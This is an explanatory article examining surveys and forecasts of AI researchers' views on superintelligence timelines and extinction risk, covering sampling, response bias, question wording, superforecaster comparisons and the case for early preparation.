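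In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam nevertheless answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not", inferring a lack of concern from a survey question that allowed only one concern as an answer. Etzioni had made much the same mistake nine years earlier with his question about dates.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked directly about inevitability, the subject of Dafoe and Russell's joke headline. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest chose neither. General intelligence is usually a lower bar than superintelligence, so the headline's 75 percent was probably much too high. About 5 percent of those who considered general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed.

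O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, which suggests that mixed views are the most common among researchers. Luye Bao and two colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21 percent were simply positive, and about 10 percent were sceptical. The survey covered social risks of every kind, so it is not evidence about extinction, but it fits the AI Impacts finding that most researchers give some probability to both extremes.

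### Whether to slow down

A researcher who takes the danger seriously might want AI to develop more slowly. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic about humanity's future. Slightly more chose a faster pace (38 percent) than a slower one (35 percent), and 27 percent chose the current speed. Only 5 percent of all respondents chose "much slower".

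In November 2026 the news site Digital Journal reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This looks like a big change, and Sandle took it as a sign that unease about the pace of AI was no longer limited to a small group of safety campaigners.

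In 2023, 35 percent of respondents already preferred a slower pace. Opinion may well have moved a long way since then, given how much AI has advanced, but the difference between that figure and Sandle's "more than half" does not measure the change. Grace and colleagues asked which speed would make people feel most optimistic, not which they would support, and they asked about AI progress in general rather than the frontier. They also gave no option for stopping, so anyone who wanted a halt had to settle for "much slower". Sandle's figure combines people who want to slow down with people who want to stop, although these are very different policies.

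To find out whether researchers have changed their minds, someone would have to ask a similar sample the 2023 question again. The results would still need careful interpretation, because researchers might want a slower pace out of concern about mass unemployment or widespread deepfakes, without expecting a catastrophe.

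## How samples, response rates and wording change the answers

Etzioni thought Bostrom should have polled the Fellows of the AAAI instead of the people he chose. Dafoe and Russell preferred the TOP100 group. Neither side explained why its group should count as the experts. The choice matters because different groups have given quite different answers to the same questions.

### Four kinds of expert

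| Group | How people got on the list | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI Fellows (Etzioni, 2016) | Significant contributions, usually over at least ten years | 193 | 80 | 41% |
| TOP100 (Müller and Bostrom, 2013) | Citations over a whole career | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| AGI (Müller and Bostrom, 2012) | Attending a conference | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Conference authors (AI Impacts, 2016) | A paper at one of two conferences in 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
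| Conference and journal authors (AI Impacts, 2023) | A paper at one of six venues in 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

Each list has a weakness. The Fellows and the most-cited authors qualified through work done over whole careers, so many of them are known for work on older methods. Someone with a recent conference paper knows the current methods but may still be a student. The people at the AGI conferences had probably thought about human-level AI more than anyone else, but few people who consider it hopeless would attend a conference on building it.

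Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to all their groups, so wording can't explain the differences between the groups. The mean chance of existential catastrophe was 24 percent in the AGI group and 6 percent among the Greek researchers. The AGI group also gave an extremely good outcome a 28 percent chance, so it wasn't simply more pessimistic. It put just over half of its probability on the two extremes, compared with 28 percent in the TOP100 group. These two groups may have been picturing different technologies. Asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46 percent of the AGI group and nobody in the TOP100 group chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software.

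### Whether seniority matters

If Etzioni was right to prefer the Fellows, senior researchers should see things differently from junior ones. Grace and colleagues checked this for the timeline forecasts in their 2016 survey and found that neither citations nor years since starting a PhD predicted when a researcher expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Region did. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 30 years, while those from North America needed 74 years. The gap between China and the United States was wider still, at 28 years against 76. A pollster who wanted a late date would therefore do better to pick Americans than to pick professors. (The TOP100 group included many Americans.)

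The choice of subfield mattered much less. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked AI and robotics experts an almost identical question. The AI experts' median date was 2061 and the roboticists' was 2065, compared with 2057 for the machine-learning authors in the 2016 survey.

The evidence so far concerns dates. The best evidence about harm comes from 2023, when Grace and colleagues broke down answers about an extremely bad outcome by respondents' seniority.

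| Respondents in 2023 | Gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| All | 58% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 55% |
| At least 20 years in their current field | 48% |

People with long careers were a little less worried, but even in the most experienced group, nearly half gave at least 5 percent. Most of Etzioni's Fellows would presumably belong in the lower rows. The table therefore gives little support to the idea that only people who don't know the field well worry about extinction, though opinion among senior researchers may have changed between 2016 and 2023.

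### How missing replies distort a result

Even with a perfect list of experts, a survey can mislead if experts with one view are more likely to reply. Suppose a pollster writes to 1,000 researchers, half of whom are worried about AI. If 30 percent of the worried researchers reply but only 10 percent of the others do, the pollster gets 150 worried answers and 50 unworried ones. Seventy-five percent of the respondents are worried, compared with 50 percent of the researchers contacted. With the same response rates, writing to 10,000 researchers would still give 75 percent.

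For any average, the size of the error is

share who did not reply × (average among those who replied − average among those who did not).

A low response rate biases a survey's average only if the people who reply would answer differently, on average, from those who don't. The error is the difference between the two groups' averages multiplied by the share who didn't reply. In 2023, respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 9 percent on average, but 85 percent of the researchers contacted had not replied. If those researchers would have averaged 4 percent, the survey overstated the mean by 0.85 × 5, or a little over 4 points, and the true mean was under 5 percent.

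Uneven response rates raised the average estimate of risk when Müller and Bostrom pooled their groups. The AGI group was the most worried and the most likely to reply, while only a tenth of the Greek association replied. If everyone invited had replied, and each group's average had stayed the same, the mean estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would have been 12 percent instead of 18.

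One can also calculate the range of possible results without assuming anything about the people who did not answer. Of the 193 Fellows whom Etzioni contacted, 74 said that superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. Depending on what the 113 who did not answer thought, the true share was between 38 and 97 percent. The same calculation for 2023 puts the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance between 9 and 94 percent. The ends of these ranges are implausible, but narrowing them takes evidence about the nonrespondents.

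### Looking for the people who did not answer

To test directly for non-response bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. They left out the AGI group, which they thought was already biased the other way, and the Greek association, because they didn't know which of its members had replied.

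Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer, and three did. The published differences imply that the two from the TOP100 group gave HLMI, on average, a 50 percent chance by 2025 and 90 percent by 2030. The one from the PT-AI group expected it decades later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later. That is true, but three answers could hardly have provided any. The views of the 25 who still refused would be the most useful to have, since Hubert Dreyfus was surely not the only one with a principled objection.

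AI Impacts put much more effort into getting people to reply. In 2023 Grace and colleagues tested their invitation on two small groups and offered only one of them $50. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the researchers offered the money to everyone. They also announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they took part. This did not fully hide the topic, because the emails carried some of the researchers' names and linked to earlier editions of the survey.

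Grace points out in the AI Impacts FAQ that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get a response rate of about 10 percent, so her survey's 15 percent was not unusually low. This doesn't show that 15 percent is enough, and her other evidence is more useful.

Grace first considers people who started the survey but didn't finish, perhaps because questions about extinction annoyed them. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. She calculated a worst case in which the people who left or skipped the extinction question were the least worried, and the median was still 5 percent. Her argument is weaker for 2022, when 27 percent of respondents did not finish, though the median that year was also 5 percent.

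Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, the share putting it at 5 percent or more would fall from 58 percent to 49 percent. This assumption is extreme because these people could see only three pages of questions, and extinction came up only on the third.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61 percent as common. Researchers from Asia tended to be more worried but were slightly less likely than average to reply, which if anything lowered the level of concern the survey found.

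Margaret Mitchell, the ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored a survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract people with less email and people "keen to have their voices heard", and so more junior ones. Judging by citations, she was right. In 2016 non-respondents averaged about 4,500 citations and respondents about 2,700, a difference that Grace and colleagues called small. In 2023 researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to reply as the average invitee. This can't have changed the 2023 results on harm much, because highly cited researchers gave nearly the same answers as everyone else. Mitchell also worried that surveys miss the wisdom of senior people, which citation counts don't measure.

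Comparisons like these can detect only the kinds of bias that show up in public records. Two researchers of the same age, sex and fame can still disagree about extinction, and one may take the survey because of their view. Grace admits that people who work on AI safety are probably keener to take part, and a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5 percent among those who had hardly thought about them.

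That is strong evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5 percent, but weaker evidence about sceptics like Thomas Dietterich, who had thought about the subject and refused to take part. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined a link to explain why. Out of tens of thousands, 12 did, and two of them objected to possible consequences of such research, such as more campaigning to slow AI down. She thinks it unlikely that even a tenth of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. If a tenth did, and all of them would have answered below 5 percent, the 58 percent in 2023 would shrink to 53.

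### Who paid for the survey

According to Scientific American, some researchers suspected that AI Impacts' funding had influenced how its survey asked about existential risk. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available and treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with its focus on extinction at the expense of other problems.

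Grace replied that she could hardly prove she was not an effective altruist without denouncing the movement. She pointed out that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people thought. In the FAQ she added that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone. Much of her funding went to paying about 2,000 respondents $50 each. She argued that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to satisfy funders.

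These are good replies to a charge of dishonesty, but the more plausible criticism is that funders who worry about extinction naturally support researchers who want to ask about it, so the survey has several questions about extinction. That explains the choice of topic better than it explains the answers. Respondents could enter zero, and in 2022 a quarter of them did. Half of the 2023 respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Still, someone with different interests would have written a different survey, as O'Donovan and colleagues did when they asked for people's single greatest worry.

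### How many say "never"

The share of experts who think advanced AI will never arrive depends heavily on what they are asked to imagine. At AI@50, the 2006 anniversary conference, an audience of veterans, graduate students and a few theorists voted on several questions using wireless devices. Müller and Bostrom later published some of the results.

| Survey | What would happen | "Never" |
|---|---|---|
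| AI@50, 2006 | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| AI@50, 2006 | People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 21% |
| AI@50, 2006 | People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 14% |
| Fellows, 2016 | Superintelligence | 25% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI reaches a 10% chance | 1% |
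| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI reaches a 50% chance | 4% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI reaches a 90% chance | 16% |

At AI@50, the share fell from 41 to 14 percent in the same audience on the same day, though not everyone voted on every question. A researcher who thinks machines will never have consciousness or emotions, and so will never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, might still expect them to do nearly all human work.

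Müller and Bostrom's respondents could also express partial doubt. A researcher who thought HLMI had a 70 percent chance of ever arriving would name a year for the 10 and 50 percent marks and tick "never" only for 90. Etzioni's survey allowed one answer, so a Fellow who ticked "never" presumably put the chance of superintelligence ever arriving below 50 percent. The closest match in Müller and Bostrom's survey is the 4 percent who ticked "never" at the 50 percent mark.

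The large gap between 25 and 4 percent has at least three possible causes. Superintelligence is harder to build than HLMI, the Fellows were a different group from Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and sceptics like Dreyfus had refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Nobody can separate these causes with the published data. Etzioni's 25 percent, and the 75 percent in Dafoe and Russell's joke headline, therefore show only how one group answered one question.

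### 2047 or 2116

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about complete automation in two ways. Some respondents, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI). Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation (full automation of labor). The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50 percent chance of full automation of labor by 2116. The dates are far apart even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

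The gap was larger in earlier editions, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. One possible reason is that the second group considered particular jobs before giving a date for all occupations. They estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of a job that is hard to automate are likely to give a late date. Also, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

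A smaller change in wording also changed the forecasts. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, while the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers. The median respondent who was asked for years gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 20 years, compared with 30 percent among those asked for probabilities. The latter group gave full automation of labor a 2 percent chance within the same period.

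Etzioni offered his Fellows fixed periods of years, while Müller and Bostrom fixed the probabilities and asked for the years. In all three AI Impacts surveys, fixing the years produced later forecasts than fixing the probabilities. The Fellows did not give probabilities, so the comparison isn't exact, but the same people might well have given later forecasts in Etzioni's survey than in Müller and Bostrom's. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote that there was no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate forecasts, and they averaged the two.

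Adamczewski found evidence that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the date for full automation of labor, although Grace and colleagues gave both equal prominence. When he combined the two questions and used medians instead of means, he got a 50 percent chance by 2073. He would rather not publish a single year, and summarizes the experts' view as a range: full automation is unlikely by 2048 (20 percent) but will probably be feasible by 2103 (80 percent).

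### Five percent or one in 15 million

The largest effect of wording on record concerns estimates of human extinction. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) covers the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and a separate survey of 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, and their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2 percent.

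In a follow-up, graduates from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5 percent; for extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million.

The format and the examples had changed at the same time, so it is unclear which was responsible. The format probably contributed something. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than the equivalent "5%". Someone who wants to express a slight worry may therefore choose a lower probability when answering in the form "1 in X". But this can hardly account for a factor of 750,000, and a list of examples that includes death by lightning can lead people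 to think of odds in the millions.

If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their 5 percent would mean almost nothing. Grace doubts that they do, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also entered 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant a tiny number. She adds that people who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other small probabilities, don't give lower answers than the rest.

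Her argument makes a collapse to one in millions very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller drop. In the forum discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute guessed that the format affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public. Another commenter replied that an effect smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If a change of format divided researchers' answers by only 100, their 5 percent would become 1 in 2,000. Asking a random half of the next AI Impacts sample the "1 in X" question would cheaply settle how much the format affects researchers' answers.

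### Experts and superforecasters

The tournament also allows a comparison between specialists and superforecasters. All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| 15 experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

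The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', though the interval is wide because there were few experts. The experts' median is close to the 5 percent that AI Impacts got for the next 100 years, from a question that also covered permanent disempowerment. Choosing superforecasters instead of AI experts would therefore have changed the result far more than choosing senior researchers instead of junior ones.

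The specialists were not a random sample of their fields. Forty-two percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect who volunteered. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the groups had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's forecasts much.

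Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers had participants predict each other's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the results to argue for the lower numbers. Among specialists, the fifth who best predicted others' answers put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1.1 percent, while the fifth who did worst put it at 32 percent. For superforecasters, the figures were 0.4 and 7 percent. People who understand their opponents' arguments may well make better forecasts. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusually high estimate would tend to do badly on this test, even if the estimate was right.

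The superforecasters' record of accurate short-term predictions is a better reason to take their low estimates seriously. It isn't decisive, because they did no better overall than the specialists on the questions settled by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress.

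## Whether a danger more than 25 years away can be set aside

Most of the Fellows expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years or never arrive, and Etzioni concluded from this that few experts saw it as a threat. His conclusion follows only if a danger beyond the foreseeable horizon needs no attention now, a premise he left unstated. Hardly anyone believes this in general, as people show when they pay into pensions in their thirties. The premise could still hold for AI, because people know roughly when they will retire and what they will need, whereas nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will do harm or what would prevent the harm.

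### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for waiting. He told a conference in March 2016, the month of the Fellows survey, that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, 2016).

Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes a longer version of Ng's Mars remark, in which he had made a more serious point. He granted that people might one day be dying of pollution on an overcrowded Mars, and that this would then be a pressing problem, but he said it was "just not productive" to work on it yet. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms from those of the time, and that no AI might turn evil for hundreds or thousands of years. He did not know how to do useful work on something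 so far away.

Ng had a point about wasted effort. In 2016 hardly anyone expected the most capable systems of 2026 to start out as programs trained to predict text. Safety research tailored to a Go-playing program might have been of little use for those systems.

Early action can also do harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, warns that premature rules could favour big companies that can afford to comply, and could hold back open-source developers and defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions never pursued. Etzioni argued in 2020 that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from existing problems, such as discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring.

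Etzioni did not strictly hold that a danger more than 25 years away can be set aside. He told Carmichael in 2016 that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, and thinking about a danger means giving it some attention. He was also willing to forecast 25 years ahead about cars, predicting in the same interview that driving would by then be a hobby, which cities might ban on their main routes.

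### Asteroids, climate and atomic energy

Three years later, Russell answered Ng directly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start on a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he reasoned, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

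Russell also thought the Mars comparison was false. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments spend huge sums on making AI more capable. He preferred to compare AI research to a plan for moving the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there.

The asteroid example shows that a distant date is not enough reason to wait, but it doesn't show that AI is a similar case, because astronomers could calculate when the asteroid would hit and how much damage it would do.

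Dafoe and Russell had made a closer comparison in MIT Technology Review, writing that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Those risks are uncertain too, and solutions take decades. But by 2016 scientists had measured the warming and knew its cause, and every year of delay added to the gases in the atmosphere. Muehlhauser had been more careful in his article for the World Economic Forum, where he suggested two possible comparisons without claiming to know which was right. The study of AI risk might be where climate science was in 1975, when a few scientists had gathered an initial case and there was no consensus, or where research on ozone-damaging chemicals was in 1980, shortly before that problem turned out to be manageable.

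Dafoe and Russell's other example was about experts who think a technology will never work. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and detailed designs for reactors and bombs followed within a few years.

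Dafoe and Russell chose the Rutherford story because he turned out to be wrong. Someone on the other side could cite the eminent researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference and were far too optimistic. Experts have erred in both directions, so the range of plausible dates should be wider than they suggest. A wider range includes more early dates, which supports early work more than waiting.

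### When early work pays

Whether to start early depends largely on how long preparation takes and how much warning people will get. A made-up example shows why.

Suppose that in 2016 a government expects superintelligence to arrive in 2056. It estimates a 5 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone if nobody has prepared, and a 4 percent chance if somebody has. Preparation takes 30 years, can't be hurried, and costs $100 million a year. A reliable warning will come in 2046, ten years before superintelligence arrives.

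If the government starts in 2016, it finishes in 2046 with ten years to spare. If it waits for the warning, it finishes in 2076, twenty years too late. Starting early therefore cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths avoided is

1% × 8 billion = 80 million,

at a total cost of $3 billion, or about $38 for each death. American regulators typically treat the prevention of one death as worth about $10 million. The work would still be a bargain if it were a thousand times less effective, although even an unprepared world would have a 95 percent chance of surviving.

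If preparation takes 8 years instead of 30, a government that waits for the warning in 2046 finishes in 2054, in time. Starting early no longer makes anyone safer, and researchers in 2046 would know much more about the machine they were preparing for. Waiting is now the better choice, even though the arrival date and the chance of catastrophe have not changed.

The date does affect when preparation has to start. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in 2096, even a 30-year project could wait until 2066. A Fellow who expected it in several centuries could reasonably have wanted to wait. One who expected it in 2050 could not, unless preparation would be quick, but Etzioni counted both as "more than 25 years".

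Ng could also reject the example by arguing that nobody can do useful work so far in advance. If so, the early start wouldn't reduce the 5 percent at all, and the $3 billion would be wasted. That is a real possibility, but a survey of predicted dates can't support a claim about whether early research would be useful.

### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020 Etzioni argued that people would have enough warning to prepare for human-level AI. He proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. Each canary was an ability that AI lacked, and it would collapse when AI gained that ability, a sign that further breakthroughs were on the horizon. People would then have "ample time" before human-level AI to design off switches and decide which red lines it must not cross. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about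 to destroy civilization"*, a post on LessWrong, reprints his article in full and answers it paragraph by paragraph.

Until then, Etzioni thought, preparing for superintelligence was like Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. He objected that such reasoning can justify almost anything, since one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes Christians.

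This is a good objection to arguments from infinite losses, but the case for early preparation doesn't need such an argument. The blogger replied that human-level AI in the near future was much more likely than a house fire, and people buy insurance against fires. Still, Sarma and colleagues share some of Etzioni's worry. Anyone can defend one more safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe, so the argument needs some limit.

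The blogger's main reply was that Etzioni gave no estimate of how long people would have after one of his warning signs, or "canaries," appeared, and no reason to think it would be long. If the signs appear only when human-level AI is close, it will be too late to begin a project that takes many years. The blogger, writing as COVID-19 was beginning to spread, compared waiting for these signs to funding disease control only after the first local outbreak.

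A warning sign could also appear too early, and people might stop paying attention when nothing terrible followed. By 2026, Etzioni's four "canaries" were in very different states.

**Limited Turing tests.** A computer passes the full Turing test if a person cannot tell it from a human in conversation. Etzioni thought this would come too late to serve as a warning, so he proposed easier versions. He told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. A substantive conversation on a rich topic would count as the warning sign, and chatbots have managed that since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than three years after his article.

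**Self-driving cars.** Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within limited areas. This only partly meets Etzioni's warning sign, which was human-level driving, including in unusual situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the road. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), forecasters were still being asked in late 2025 when self-driving cars would provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips.

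Another of Etzioni's warning signs is an AI doctor that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues across a wide range of cases. Chatbots can question a patient and suggest a diagnosis, but no AI does a doctor's whole job, so this sign hasn't appeared either.

**Automatic formulation of learning problems.** A person who wants to drive decides to take lessons, notices that parking is the hard part and practises it. Etzioni thought that no machine could even remotely do this for itself. The best evidence in 2026 comes from AI research, where part of the job is deciding what a model should learn and from which data. The Korean news article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) reports that the share of research and development tasks at Anthropic that AI completed alone, with people only supervising, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.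 People may still have chosen the problem in most of those tasks, so the figure does not prove that this warning sign has appeared, but "not even remotely" is no longer a tenable description.

Etzioni called his list illustrative and did not say how many of the warning signs on it, which he called canaries, had to appear before people should act. A later book chapter, *Artificial Canaries*, offers a prototype method for choosing warning signs, including some for progress towards HLMI. Sarma and colleagues suggest two thresholds that would be easier to check. They say governments should rethink any plan that assumes a long wait if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

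### How long the warning might last

The Anthropic figures come from a September 2026 paper by 22 researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had answered Etzioni's survey. They expect that within two years AI will be able to do most complex AI research projects, the kind that take people months. If AI then builds better AI, years of progress could happen in months. Anyone waiting for a clearer warning may then lose the chance to act, as the headline of Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026) suggests.

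Some of the 22 work for the companies building these systems, so they know the research well but also benefit if it seems powerful. Sarma and colleagues argue that AI companies may need to automate more and more of their research just to keep up the current pace. If so, the rising share of automated research would not mean that progress was about to accelerate.

Even a long warning helps only if people use it. Etzioni had expected people to use the time after a warning sign to design off switches and agree on red lines. In July 2026, more than three years after AI met his warning sign for conversation, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately.

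### Ten years on

The "next 10 years" that no Fellow chose ended in March 2026. Superintelligence had not arrived, so all 80 were right about that.

AI has nevertheless gone far beyond what Etzioni described in 2016, when no program could score above 60 percent on an eighth-grade science test. It wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic's developers approved in May 2026. That month the evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November 2026. Armstrong and colleagues had used the hypothesis in 2014 as their example of a problem that needs a new insight.

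None of this meets Bostrom's definition, which requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI exceeds the best people in some fields, but in others it makes mistakes that a competent person would not. Shengjia Zhao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the leading companies were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. By his account they had not reached that point yet, and even AI that did might not be much smarter than the best people, as Bostrom's definition requires.

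### How the dates moved

Researchers' forecasts for HLMI have also changed since 2016. The table gives the year by which each AI Impacts survey's combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The typical date that surveyed experts gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then became 13 years earlier between two surveys held little more than a year apart, with ChatGPT released in between. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey also gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027. Their typical date for HLMI was less than 25 years away, so it was no longer beyond Etzioni's foreseeable horizon.

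The exact years are not very reliable, since the same respondents put full automation of labor at 2116. But that date also moved earlier, by 48 years. The wording of the questions stayed the same, so neither change can come from comparing different questions.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

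Those dates are conditional. The experts first gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then named a year on the assumption that this would happen. They put 25 percent of the conditional probability before 2039 and 50 percent before 2050. If the probability rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches about 30 percent by 2041, the Fellows' 25-year mark. Multiplying by 80 percent gives

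0.80 × 30% ≈ 24%.

By the same method, the overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from different questions. Still, a roughly one-in-four chance of AGI within 15 years is far too high to set aside just because the most likely date is later.

Another LEAP question asked experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose a rapid-progress scenario as the best match for what had happened, according to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025). In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer by 2030. The experts' answer was 23 percent, which Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported as the chance of the scenario itself. However, someone who was certain that progress would be moderate could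 still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. The institute later corrected its report.

Members of the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI much sooner than the LEAP experts do, though they use a different definition. In February 2026, their combined forecast gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. They had once forecast that AGI was 50 years away.

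Recent forecasts have mostly erred by expecting AI progress too late. In 2022 experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI won gold in July 2025. In the first report of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved about a year later.

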